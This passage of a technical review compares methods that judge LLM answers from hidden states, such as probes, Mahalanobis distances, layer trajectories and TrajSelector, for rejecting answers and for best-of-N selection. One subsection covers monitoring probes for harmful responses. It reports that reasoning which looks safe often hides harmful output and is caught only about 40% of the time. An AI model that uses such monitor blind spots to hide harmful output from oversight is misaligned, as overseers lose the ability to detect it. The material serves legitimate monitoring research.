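HSRM scores higher than the best simple rule in 12 of 16 cases, but mostly by less than two points. The comparison is biased towards the simple rules, because Li and Zhu picked the best one for each case after seeing the results, and no single rule was best in every case. The AIME test has only 70 problems, so a difference of 1.7 points is about one problem.

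HSRM matched or beat EORM, a text verifier with 55 million parameters, in 15 of the 16 cases. It also beat EORM in all six tests with Llama models, by 3.1 to 8.1 points. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a much larger text verifier, was about as good as HSRM on GSM8K but did better on the harder sets, especially AIME. Its weights take up about 15 gigabytes, compared with 4 to 7 megabytes for HSRM.

Training HSRM on more problems improved its ranking of answers. On GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, increasing the training set from 25 to 500 problems raised the within-question AUROC from 0.612 to 0.716 and accuracy from 83.4% to 86.2%.

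Li and Zhu also trained HSRM only on GSM8K or only on MATH-500 and tested it on OlympiadBench. It beat EORM at all four model sizes and came close to the 7-billion-parameter verifier. This is encouraging, but the methods are hard to tell apart on OlympiadBench. Even when HSRM was trained on OlympiadBench problems, it scored only 0.6 to 1.6 points above the best simple rule. All the verifiers also scored far below oracle pass@8, so they often failed to pick a correct answer when one was among the eight.

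LiLaVe transferred better from GSM8K than from competition problems. When trained on GSM8K, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 on linear equations and 0.84 on MATH-500, compared with 0.72 on GSM8K and 0.53 on linear equations when trained on competition problems.

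## Tests on single answers

Many studies score each answer on its own, usually one per question, and check whether correct answers get higher scores than incorrect ones. LiLaVe's AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.93 come from tests of this kind. A system can use such scores to reject doubtful answers or pass them to a person, and to flag harmful ones.

### Rejecting answers

A system that rejects answers needs a threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes how to set one for any uncertainty score, using a separate set of labeled answers. For each possible threshold, the method computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the accepted answers. It then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound stays within a chosen target, such as 10%. If 18 of 300 accepted answers are wrong, the error rate is 6% and a one-sided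 95% bound is about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. If 3 of 50 are wrong, the error rate is also 6%, but the bound is about 15%, which is too high.

This controls the error rate but not how many answers survive. That depends on how well the score ranks answers, which the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures. To compute it, one rejects answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and tracks the average quality of the rest. If $A$ is the area under the resulting curve,

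$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

where "random" means rejecting in random order and "oracle" means rejecting the worst answers first. A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means that the score tends to reject the better answers.

For example, suppose four answers, from most to least certain, are right, wrong, right and wrong. The average quality of the remaining answers is 0.5 before any are rejected, then 0.667, 0.5 and 1 as the least certain answers are rejected one by one. The mean of these four values is 0.667, compared with 0.792 for the oracle and 0.5 for random rejection, so the PRR is (0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.57. The AUROC for the same order is 0.75. Unlike AUROC, the PRR also works with continuous quality scores, such as those for summaries.

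The PRR of the same score can differ a lot between datasets. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the probability of the whole answer from Qwen3-14B had a PRR of 0.738 on TriviaQA but 0.483 on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions.

A score can be good for rejection even if it can't rank answers to the same question. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard question, accepting only the answers that score 0.9 raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, even though all answers to a question get the same score. A test with one answer per question can't detect this weakness, because it never compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question. A good result is evidence that the score is useful for rejection on similar questions, but not that it is useful for best-of-N. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, for instance, using a probe to pick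 the highest-scoring of 32 answers from Qwen3-14B gave the right answer to 77.8% of TriviaQA questions, about the same as majority voting (77.1%) and well below the ceiling of 87.9%.

### Distance from good answers

The regression method of Vazhentsev and colleagues scores an answer by how far its hidden states lie from those of good answers. "Good" means an exact match with the reference on five of their datasets and an AlignScore above 0.3 on the other six.

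The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the states normally vary in each direction. In one dimension, it is the squared deviation from the mean divided by the variance. With several uncorrelated dimensions, these terms add up. Suppose the states of good answers have a variance of 4 in the first dimension and 0.25 in the second. A token that deviates by 2 in the first and 1 in the second has a distance of 4/4 + 1/0.25 = 5. The smaller deviation contributes four times as much as the larger one because good answers vary little in that dimension. The inverse covariance matrix in the full formula extends this to correlated dimensions.

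A token can also be far from good answers just because it is rare in any text. The relative version corrects for this by subtracting the distance from a background set of tokens:

$$d_{\text{rel}}(h) = d_{\text{good}}(h) - d_{\text{background}}(h)$$

A technical term with distances of 5 and 4.5 has a relative distance of only 0.5. A token with distances of 5 and 2 has a relative distance of 3, because it is unusual for a good answer but fairly ordinary otherwise.

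Besides the ten principal components $c_1, \dots, c_{10}$ of the layers' average distances, the regression can use the probability $P$ of the whole answer:

$$u = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{10} \beta_j c_j + \beta_{11} P$$

A high $u$ means an uncertain answer.

The method estimates the means and covariances on one part of the training data and fits the regression on the other, because distances come out too small for tokens used in the estimate. With thousands of dimensions, the difference between these tokens and new ones can be large. For 10,000 independent, normally distributed tokens with 4,096 dimensions, the average distance is 4,096 for the tokens used in the estimate but about 6,940 for new ones. With 100,000 tokens, the average for new tokens falls to about 4,270. The split therefore matters most on datasets with short answers, which provide few tokens.

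Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the method on eleven datasets, with up to 5,000 training and 2,000 test questions each. The table shows the PRR for the relative distances combined with the answer's probability, for the probability alone, and for the best of twelve baselines. They measured answer quality by accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects, and by AlignScore on the rest.

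| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B: distances + probability | Llama: probability | Llama: best baseline | Gemma 2 9B: distances + probability | Gemma: probability | Gemma: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.179 | −0.128 | 0.129 | 0.273 | −0.139 | 0.194 |
| SamSum (chat summaries) | 0.408 | 0.218 | 0.313 | 0.362 | 0.246 | 0.375 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.016 | 0.096 | 0.242 | 0.058 | 0.053 | 0.128 |
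| PubMedQA (medical research) | 0.202 | −0.011 | 0.155 | 0.304 | −0.214 | 0.221 |
| MedQUAD (medical advice) | 0.575 | 0.356 | 0.490 | 0.528 | −0.071 | 0.345 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.353 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.368 | 0.187 | 0.460 |
| CoQA (questions on a text) | 0.419 | 0.450 | 0.472 | 0.475 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.542 | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.607 | 0.614 | 0.624 |
| TriviaQA | 0.702 | 0.687 | 0.714 | 0.790 | 0.772 | 0.779 |
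| GSM8K | 0.642 | 0.380 | 0.598 | 0.669 | 0.425 | 0.667 |
| MMLU | 0.816 | 0.405 | 0.727 | 0.769 | 0.784 | 0.784 |

The method beats the best baseline in 12 of 22 cases. This is a strict comparison, since no single baseline is best in every case, and the method's average rank was better than any baseline's for both models. Simpler methods do better on CNN/DailyMail and CoQA with both models, on TriviaQA with Llama, and on MMLU with Gemma. On CNN/DailyMail with Llama, perplexity does best, and it needs only the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. No method is much use for rejecting summaries from that dataset.

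The contribution of the hidden states varies just as much. For Llama on TriviaQA, the probability alone had a PRR of 0.687 and the distances alone had 0.394, and combining them raised the PRR only to 0.702. On GSM8K, the distances alone reached 0.606, and adding the probability raised this only to 0.642. On MMLU, the two signals complement each other, scoring 0.504 and 0.405 separately and 0.816 together.

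A second method, HUQ, combines the distance-based score and the answer's probability using ranks instead of a regression. If the distance-based score looks normal, HUQ ranks the answer by its probability. Otherwise, it uses a weighted average of the two ranks. On SciQ, HUQ scored 0.653 for Llama and 0.635 for Gemma, better than the regression and every baseline.

Two design choices made a large difference. Measuring the distance of an answer's average state, as earlier work had done, usually gave a PRR near or below zero. Measuring each token's distance and averaging the distances worked better on every dataset except SamSum. Using only good answers as the reference, instead of all answers, raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. Using more than five principal components made little difference.

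The method adds 5% to 8% to the running time, while the baselines that sample five answers and compare them add 315% to 700%. On most datasets, training it on 200 to 500 labeled answers gave results only slightly below those from the full training set.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also scored individual claims in longer texts by Mistral 7B. The distance-based regression had an AUROC of 0.647 on these claims, compared with 0.716 for CCP, a score based on output probabilities. Combining the two with HUQ raised the AUROC to 0.750.

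### Using every layer at one token

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *InternalInspector I2*, got a fixed number of features by using only the last input token instead of averaging over tokens. At every layer, they recorded that token's hidden state and the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network. For Llama 2 7B, this gives 32 layers × 3 vectors × 4,096 dimensions = 393,216 numbers. They trained a small neural network with a contrastive loss to compress these numbers, placing answers with the same label close together and answers with different labels far apart.

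On six question-answering datasets, the best version had an accuracy of 0.75 to 0.82 and an expected calibration error of 0.05 to 0.10. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which uses one hidden state, had an accuracy of 0.58 to 0.62. Without the contrastive loss, accuracy fell to 0.60 to 0.66, so the extra layers and components gave little benefit on their own. The most useful component depended on the task. Used alone, feed-forward outputs were better than attention outputs on trivia (0.70 against 0.50) but worse on questions about a given passage (0.62 against 0.73).

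Beigi and colleagues also give a proof that internal states add information about correctness beyond the question and the answer, assuming that the states contain knowledge the answer does not reveal. But the model computes these states from the question and the answer, so strictly speaking they add no information. They only make it unnecessary for a small classifier to redo the computation. States computed from the question alone also can't help choose among answers.

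In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained random forests to predict whether an answer was correct from the hidden state at its first token. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees grown on random parts of the data. The study covered six models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, and its main result is an accuracy of about 75%. The table gives averages over the six models, with the hidden-state figures taken from the best layer.

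| | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, always guessing the more common label | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, hidden states | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AUROC, hidden states | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| AUROC, logit-lens features | 0.81 | 0.80 |

A constant guess achieves 62% to 63%, which makes the accuracy less impressive. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, the gain over a constant guess was only from 0.735 to 0.785, with an AUROC of 0.616. For a chat version of Llama 2 7B, a constant guess on TriviaQA scored 0.62, slightly more than Beigi and colleagues report for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, though the prompts differed.

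The logit-lens features come from applying the model's output step to the hidden states of earlier layers, as if each were the last. This gives a probability for every next token at every layer. From these, Liu and colleagues compute, for example, how uncertain each layer's prediction is and how highly the layer ranks the token the model produced. They conclude that hidden states do nearly as well as these features. This is true for accuracy, but the AUROC of hidden states was clearly lower for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The set-up may explain part of the gap. The logit-lens classifier received all layers at once, while the hidden-state classifier received only one, and a random forest may be a poor choice for thousands of raw dimensions that each contain little information.

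For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, asking the model to rate its answer from 0 to 100 gave an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.647 for hidden states. For the two Llama 2 models, the ratings were close to chance.

Predicting from the first token could save computation, since a system could stop before writing a long answer. But two candidate answers that begin with the same token have the same hidden states at that point, however much they differ later.

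### Changes from layer to layer

The methods so far learn from labeled answers. Chain-of-Embedding, introduced by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, computes a score with a fixed formula instead. It averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens at each layer, giving a chain from the embedding $h_0$ to the last layer $h_L$, and then measures the length and angle of each step along it:

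$$M_\ell = \lVert h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell \rVert, \qquad A_\ell = \arccos\frac{h_{\ell+1} \cdot h_\ell}{\lVert h_{\ell+1}\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert}$$

With Qwen2-7B, correct answers tended to have longer steps and smaller angles, relative to the total distance $M_{0L}$ and angle $A_{0L}$ between the two ends. The first score, CoE-R, is therefore

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M_\ell}{M_{0L}} - \frac{A_\ell}{A_{0L}}\right)$$

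The toy model from earlier has layer means of (2, 2) and (1, 2). With an embedding mean of (1, 0), the steps between successive means have lengths of 2.24 and 1, and the first and last means are 2 apart, so the length part is (2.24 + 1) / (2 × 2) = 0.81. The angles between successive means are 45 and 18.4 degrees, and the angle between the first and last is 63.4 degrees, so the angle part is (45 + 18.4) / (2 × 63.4) = 0.5. The score is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.

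The second score, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow in the plane with length $M_\ell$ and direction $A_\ell$, averages the arrows and takes the length of the average, which is 1.58 in the example. One extreme angle affects CoE-C less than it affects CoE-R. But CoE-C does not divide by the distance between the ends, so it depends on the overall size of the activations.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested both scores on seven models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, against ten other methods that need no labels. These are the average AUROCs:

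| Domain | CoE-R | CoE-C | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The improvement is consistent, but the scores are weak outside mathematics. The AUROC for the model that Wang, Zhang and colleagues plotted was only 0.62 to 0.77. They describe the features of correct and incorrect answers as not overlapping, but the AUROC would then be close to 1. CoE-R also failed for Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.38, while CoE-C reached 0.77. Combining length and angle beat either one alone in 14 of 16 tests, but by less than 2.5 points in 13 of them.

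Chain-of-Embedding also depends partly on labels. The researchers used labeled answers, including some from the datasets they later tested on, to determine which direction of each feature indicates a correct answer. A user needs no labels but has to trust that the same directions hold for a new model.

The computation takes about a millisecond per answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare this with ten seconds for computing output probabilities, but a system can record those probabilities while it generates the answer.

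Output probabilities can also be a stronger baseline than these averages suggest. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.834 to 0.884 on MATH-500 for an entropy score computed from output probabilities, using four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Answer length alone reached 0.68 to 0.85 on the same problems, though only 0.48 to 0.63 on GSM8K. These figures aren't directly comparable because the experiments use a special form of sampling. Still, a new score for competition mathematics should at least beat answer length.

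### Changes from token to token

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, follow the last layer's hidden state from token to token instead of following an average from layer to layer. Their method, TRACED, first uses labeled answers to find eight directions in which the movements of correct and incorrect answers differ most. Within these eight dimensions, let $z_t$ be the state after token $t$. The two features are the net displacement per token and the average curvature:

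$$M = \frac{\lVert z_T - z_0 \rVert}{T}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_t \frac{\sqrt{\lVert v_t\rVert^2 \lVert a_t\rVert^2 - (v_t \cdot a_t)^2}}{\lVert v_t\rVert^3}$$

Here $v_t$ is the step from one token to the next and $a_t$ is the change between successive steps. Curvature is zero on a straight path and high when small steps keep changing direction. Correct answers tended to have high displacement and low curvature. A classifier fits a normal distribution to these two features for each class, then uses the distributions to compute a probability.

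Averaged over four models and six datasets, the AUROC was 0.74 for TRACED, 0.71 for logistic regression on hidden states, 0.61 for Chain-of-Embedding and 0.55 for token probabilities. Chain-of-Embedding did worse when other researchers tested it, scoring at or below chance three times on GPQA and TheoremQA, two sets of difficult science and theorem questions. TRACED beat both supervised probes in 21 of 24 cases, but five of those wins were by less than 0.002. Some of the test sets appear to be very small. For Qwen3-4B on GPQA, the AUROCs of all seven baselines are multiples of 0.02, as would happen with 25 or 50 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

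Displacement per token may partly reflect answer length. Jiang and colleagues found that the distance between start and end grows with the number of tokens $T$, roughly as $T^{0.82}$ for correct answers and $T^{0.53}$ for incorrect ones. Displacement per token therefore scales as $T^{-0.18}$ and $T^{-0.47}$, falling with length in both groups. In an answer four times as long, it would be 22% lower if the answer is correct and 48% lower if it is incorrect. Since wrong answers are often longer, some of the difference between the groups could arise even if the reasoning were equally direct.

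### Predicting harmful responses

The same approach works for labels other than correctness. Chrabąszcz and colleagues use only the hidden states from the prompt and the chain of reasoning to predict whether a reasoning model is about to give a harmful response. The written reasoning is not always a reliable guide, since it did not match the final response in harmfulness in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

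The tests used seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and harmfulness labels from another classifier, WildGuard. On the WildGuard test set, a probe that takes the maximum over tokens had an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.720 for one that uses only the last token. Language models that judged the written reasoning reached 0.66 to 0.88.

The probe can also give a probability after every token. A second classifier then receives statistics of this sequence, in six groups:

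- overall values such as the mean, maximum and variance
- upward or downward trends
- differences between the first, middle and last third of the reasoning
- sudden changes where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins
- peaks, and how often the probability crosses its mean
- the position of the maximum, and ratios between prompt and reasoning

Four training datasets, four test datasets and seven models give 112 combinations. The original probe had an AUROC below 0.70 in 34 of them, and the second classifier improved on the probe in all 34, by 21.7 points on average. There was little room for improvement where the probe was already good.

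Some of this improvement may come from correcting systematic errors in the probe rather than from patterns over time, because the second classifier is also trained on labels. One probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.307 on the Aegis dataset, so it mostly gave harmful responses lower scores than harmless ones. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.693 without any statistics over time. The second classifier reached 0.802 when trained on the same data source as the probe and 0.933 when trained on Aegis, so the statistics probably help, but by less than the raw difference suggests. A fairer baseline would be a second classifier that receives only the original probe's single score.

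The most difficult cases were those in which the reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the original probe and the second classifier each caught only about 40% of them.

Predicting mathematical errors was harder than predicting harm. The original probe's AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and from 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K, where formatting problems made some correct answers count as wrong. The second classifier, trained on six of the seven MATH categories and tested on the remaining one, beat the probe in 38 of 49 cases, by 6.3 points on average.

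The most important statistics for predicting harm described where the probability settled at the end of the reasoning, while those for predicting mathematical errors described how much it fluctuated. Harm prediction improved steadily as more of the reasoning became available. Error prediction was close to its best after 5% of the reasoning, when most solutions have barely started, so the classifier may be detecting difficult problems more than mistakes.

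## Tests on choosing among several answers

A score that works well for rejecting answers may be useless for choosing among several answers to one question, so selection needs its own tests. The accuracy of the selected answers is hard to interpret without the accuracy of majority voting on the same samples and oracle pass@N, the highest accuracy that selection could reach.

The gap between these two figures is the most a selector could gain over majority voting. If majority voting is right on 80 of 100 questions and the oracle on 87, there are seven questions on which the model generated a correct answer but the vote chose a wrong one. A selector can improve only on those seven, and it may also get some of the other 80 wrong. If it picks a wrong answer to four of the 80, it has to find the correct answer to four of the seven to match majority voting. Those seven are also hard, because the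 model gives some wrong answer at least as often as the correct one.

### Two or four samples

Majority voting is weakest when there are few votes. With two samples, the answers either agree or tie, so voting is no better than taking a single sample.

Yudin tested trajectory probes on TriviaQA, with four answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over three random seeds, the probe picked a correct answer on 56.4% of questions, compared with 51.3% for majority voting. When at least one of the four answers was correct, the probe picked a correct one 91.2% of the time. This implies that about 61.8% of the questions had a correct answer among the four (56.4 / 0.912), which is the highest score any selection method could reach. The probe therefore closed roughly half the gap between majority voting and that maximum. The 91.2% is less striking given that, by the same calculation, majority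 voting picks a correct answer about 83% of the time when there is one.

Both accuracies had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across seeds, not much less than the 5.1-point difference between them. This variation matters less if the two methods' accuracies rise and fall together, as they would if some seeds had easier test questions. The standard deviation of the difference would show whether they do. Majority voting may also be at a disadvantage on trivia, where "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" count as different answers unless a program matches them.

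On MATH, the probe beat majority voting by 2.1 points with two samples, and the gain was positive for all three seeds. But a majority vote between two answers is no better than a random pick, so this result shows only that the probe beats chance. With four samples, where the vote carries some information, the gain shrank to 0.6 points with a standard deviation of 1.0, which is not significant. With 32 samples, the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* only tied majority voting.

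The useful information was spread across the layers on TriviaQA but concentrated in the last third on MATH. A probe that used only late layers would therefore suit mathematics but could lose information about factual recall. Yudin found that a single probe trained on both kinds of question can match probes trained on each separately, so a system may not need to know in advance which kind it will receive.

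### Voting among the top-ranked answers

With 64 samples, a vote is harder to beat, but a score can be used to choose which answers are counted. Clue computes each solution's delta feature, the change in hidden states between the markers that open and close the reasoning. It scores each solution by the distance from this feature to the success centroid, the average delta feature of correct solutions to older competition problems.

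Liang and colleagues ranked 64 solutions per problem by this distance, then either returned the top-ranked answer or took a majority vote among the top 4, 8 or 16. The table converts their percentages into numbers of questions. Each year of AIME has 30 questions, and this version of GPQA has 198.

| Model and test | Average single sample | Majority of 64 | Top-ranked answer | Majority of top 16 | Oracle |
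|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 13.5 | 17 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 10.5 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 83 | 88 | 92 | 88 | 166 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 23.8 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 22.6 | 24 | 23 | 25 | 27 |
| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 109 | 112 | 104 | 118 | 175 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 26.1 | 27 | 27 | 28 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 22.7 | 25 | 25 | 26 | 28 |
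| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 109 | 121 | 112 | 124 | 188 |

The best-known result is in the first row, where accuracy rose from 56.7% to 70.0%, a gain of four questions out of 30. *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, the 2026 version of the paper, gives it as the main example. Even if the two methods differed only on those four questions, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about one time in eight.

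The other rows are better evidence that voting among the top 16 helps than of how much it helps. It was never worse than voting among all 64, and it gained nine questions out of 180 on the AIME tests and nine out of 594 on GPQA. The three models answered the same questions, so these tests are not fully independent.

Returning the top-ranked answer was less reliable. It did worse than majority voting in three of the nine cases, trailing by eight or nine questions on GPQA for the two larger models. For Polaris-4B, the top-ranked answer was right on 104 questions, fewer than the 109 expected from choosing an answer at random, yet voting among the top 16 gave that model its largest gain. The solutions nearest the centroid may be unusual in some way unrelated to correctness, or part of the difference may be luck. The centroids came from mathematics problems, so they may also be poorly suited to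 science questions.

Clue helped most where the model's own probabilities poorly predicted which answers were correct. DeepConf, which reranks solutions by token probabilities, did about as well as Clue on DeepSeek-8B. On the other two models, DeepConf did worse than a plain majority vote in four of six cases and tied it in the other two.

#### Models trained by imitation

Liang and colleagues also tested two models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-4B, that had been trained to imitate another model's solutions. Reranking by these models' own hidden states barely matched majority voting or fell below it. They then ran the same solutions through models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, and reranked them by those models' hidden states. Accuracy on DeepSeek-7B's solutions was 80.0%, compared with 76.7% for majority voting. Accuracy on Qwen3-4B's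 solutions was 83.3%, compared with 80.0% using Qwen3-4B's own hidden states.

Their explanation is that imitation trains a model only on good solutions, so it never learns to represent failure separately. This is plausible, but each improvement is a single question on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-8B, which was also trained on another model's solutions, gained from Clue on all three tests in the table.

#### Labeling solutions right or wrong

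Clue can also label each solution by the nearer of its two centroids, without comparing it with other solutions. A test set may contain mostly correct or mostly incorrect solutions, so the baseline gives every solution the more common label. The table compares Clue and this baseline with GPT-4o as a judge. For AIME, the GPT-4o column uses the more accurate of two set-ups, in which GPT-4o was given only the text after the reasoning.

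| Accuracy (%) | Clue | GPT-4o | Always the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 80.9 | 58.6 | 55 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 85.2 | 59.2 | 65 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, WebInstruct | 60.4 | 54.0 | 68 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 81.1 | 80.1 | 79 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 75 |
| Polaris-4B, WebInstruct | 59.2 | 48.1 | 56 |

Clue is far better than the baseline for Nemotron-1.5B on AIME but only two or three points better for Polaris-4B. Even so, it can partly distinguish Polaris-4B's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. On AIME 2024, it recognised 89.5% of the correct solutions and 51.3% of the incorrect ones, an average of 70%, compared with 50% for a constant guess.

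On WebInstruct, the set of questions from physics, law, finance and the humanities, always giving the more common label beats Clue by eight points for Nemotron-1.5B. Liang and colleagues call the WebInstruct results strong evidence that hidden states encode correctness outside mathematics, but they compare Clue only with GPT-4o, which does even worse. These results are weak evidence for that claim, but they don't rule it out, because a classifier with a badly placed threshold can still rank answers usefully.

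Even the good AIME figures pool solutions to different problems. Nemotron-1.5B never solved seven of the 30 problems from 2024, so a classifier that recognised those seven would correctly label 448 of the 1,920 solutions as wrong without distinguishing between solutions to the same problem. The 2025 version of the paper also reports no control for reasoning length. Wrong solutions to competition problems are often longer, and the two markers can be thousands of tokens apart, so ranking by length alone would have been a useful baseline.

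The distance rule also averages unscaled distances. Hidden states usually grow in magnitude from layer to layer, so this average depends mostly on the last layers. The same growth can increase the distance between the two centroids in later layers, so a larger distance doesn't necessarily mean the classes are better separated. A gap of 20 in a layer where individual solutions vary by 20 separates the classes less well than a gap of 2 in a layer where they vary by 0.5. The paper's plots are better evidence of separation because they show less overlap between the classes in the final layer.

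### From step scores to one answer score

Clue uses only the start and end of the reasoning. A method that scores every reasoning step has to combine many scores into one, and its training data needs a label for each of those steps.

*TrajSelector* splits the reasoning at blank lines and takes the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each step. A linear layer converts these vectors to the width used by a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which processes them in order as if they were tokens. For each step $t$, the small model outputs three probabilities that add up to 1: right ($r_t$), wrong ($w_t$) and a neutral buffer ($b_t$). The score of an answer with $T$ steps is the mean probability of "right":

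$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Three steps with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 give a mean score of 0.7. In a solution with 200 steps, a single bad step can directly lower the mean by at most 0.005. However, the small model has access to all earlier steps when it scores a later one, so a mistake can also lower the scores of later steps.

The training labels come only from the final answer. If the answer is correct, every step gets the label $y = 1$, and if not, every step gets $y = 0$. Many of these labels are wrong, since failed solutions usually contain sound steps. The buffer is meant to absorb them through the loss

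$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y\ln(r_t + b_t) + (1-y)\ln(w_t + b_t)\,\big]$$

Suppose a step has $r = 0.6$, $b = 0.3$ and $w = 0.1$. It adds 0.11 to the sum if the final answer is correct and 0.92 if it is incorrect. If the buffer's 0.3 were moved to "wrong", the loss for a correct answer would be 0.51. The buffer therefore reduces the loss from being unsure about a step when the final answer is correct.

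This formula may make it too easy to assign steps to the neutral buffer class. Putting every step entirely in the buffer gives a loss of zero whatever the labels are, and all answers then get a score of zero. Training evidently did not reach that solution, because the three-class version selected better answers than an ordinary two-class one. Neutral steps also count as zero in the mean, so long exploratory passages lower an answer's score even if they contain no mistakes.

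#### Results by number of samples

*TrajSelector* reports results on six sets of competition problems with a total of 260 questions. The solutions came from Qwen3-8B. Adding up the correct answers across the six sets gives the following totals:

| Samples | Random pick | Majority voting | TrajSelector | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 111 | 121 | 131 |
| 10 | 107 | 108 | 124 | 148 |
| 16 | 104 | 122 | 130 | 161 |
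| 32 | 104 | 124 | 137 | 168 |
| 48 | 102 | 130 | 143 | 171 |
| 64 | 107 | 144 | 150 | 183 |

TrajSelector beats majority voting at every number of samples, by 6 to 16 questions. The accuracy of a random pick should not depend on the number of samples, so its range from 100 to 107 roughly indicates the noise. TrajSelector closes half the gap between majority voting and the oracle with five samples, but 15% with 64. Much of that drop comes from one set of 100 problems, BeyondAIME, on which majority voting made a surprisingly large jump from 25 correct answers with 48 samples to 35 with 64.

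The lead is smaller for the other two generators. With 32 samples from Qwen3-4B, TrajSelector got 137 questions right and majority voting got 130, with an oracle of 173. For Qwen3-14B, TrajSelector got 145 and majority voting got 142, with an oracle of 179. The paper reports an average accuracy of 67.86% for TrajSelector on Qwen3-14B, which would be 7.6 points above majority voting. But the counts in the same table give an average of about 62.3%, which reduces the lead to about two points.

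A side experiment used the trained scorer to select 1,000 of 114,000 worked solutions for fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The resulting model scored 86.4% on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% after training on a random 1,000, 78.8% with a set selected by people, and 84.8% with the best set selected using a text-based reward model.

#### Labels for individual steps

Process reward models usually learn from labels for individual steps. One way to get these labels without human graders is to continue the solution several times from each step and count how many continuations reach the correct answer. For a solution with 20 steps and eight continuations per step, this takes 160 extra generations.

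*Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning* (2025) avoids this cost by having a language model judge each step. The judge can be a larger model such as DeepSeek-R1 or the generator itself, and neither needs a reference answer. The method, originally called UHeads and later ReProbe, trains a network with fewer than 10 million parameters on attention weights and token probabilities instead of hidden states. Its results therefore show that a small network can use a model's internals, but not that hidden states are the best part to use. The paper reports that the method matches or beats process reward models at judging steps and at best-of-N selection.

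The quality of these labels depends on the judge. Without reference answers, GPT-4o judged only half of the WebInstruct solutions correctly, and a generator that grades its own steps may miss its own mistakes. Step labels have the advantage of showing where a solution went wrong. A probe trained on them can compare several next steps before the solution is finished, which a probe trained on outcomes learns to do only indirectly.

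### Comparisons with reward models

A method that beats a reward model may still do worse than majority voting. *TrajSelector* also tested seven reward models, most of them with about 7 billion parameters. With 32 samples, majority voting got 124 answers correct, while six of the reward models got between 105 and 119 and the best got 127.

This matters for SWIFT, the gated linear scorer, because Guo and colleagues compared it with reward models but not with majority voting, and did not report the oracle. They used three generators of 3 to 8 billion parameters, 500 test questions per dataset, and 4, 16 or 64 samples per question. The table gives the average accuracy over the nine combinations of generator and sample count. The last column shows Eurus-7B, one of the reward models, after further training on the questions and answers used to train SWIFT.

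| Dataset | SWIFT | Best of six reward models | Eurus-7B after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 57.5 | 52.9 | 51.1 |
| GSM8K | 89.0 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| AQuA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 72.8 | 70.2 | 67.9 |
| Imbue (predicting what code returns) | 71.7 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 80.8 | 73.8 | 77.8 |
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 93.3 | 72.0 | 93.2 |

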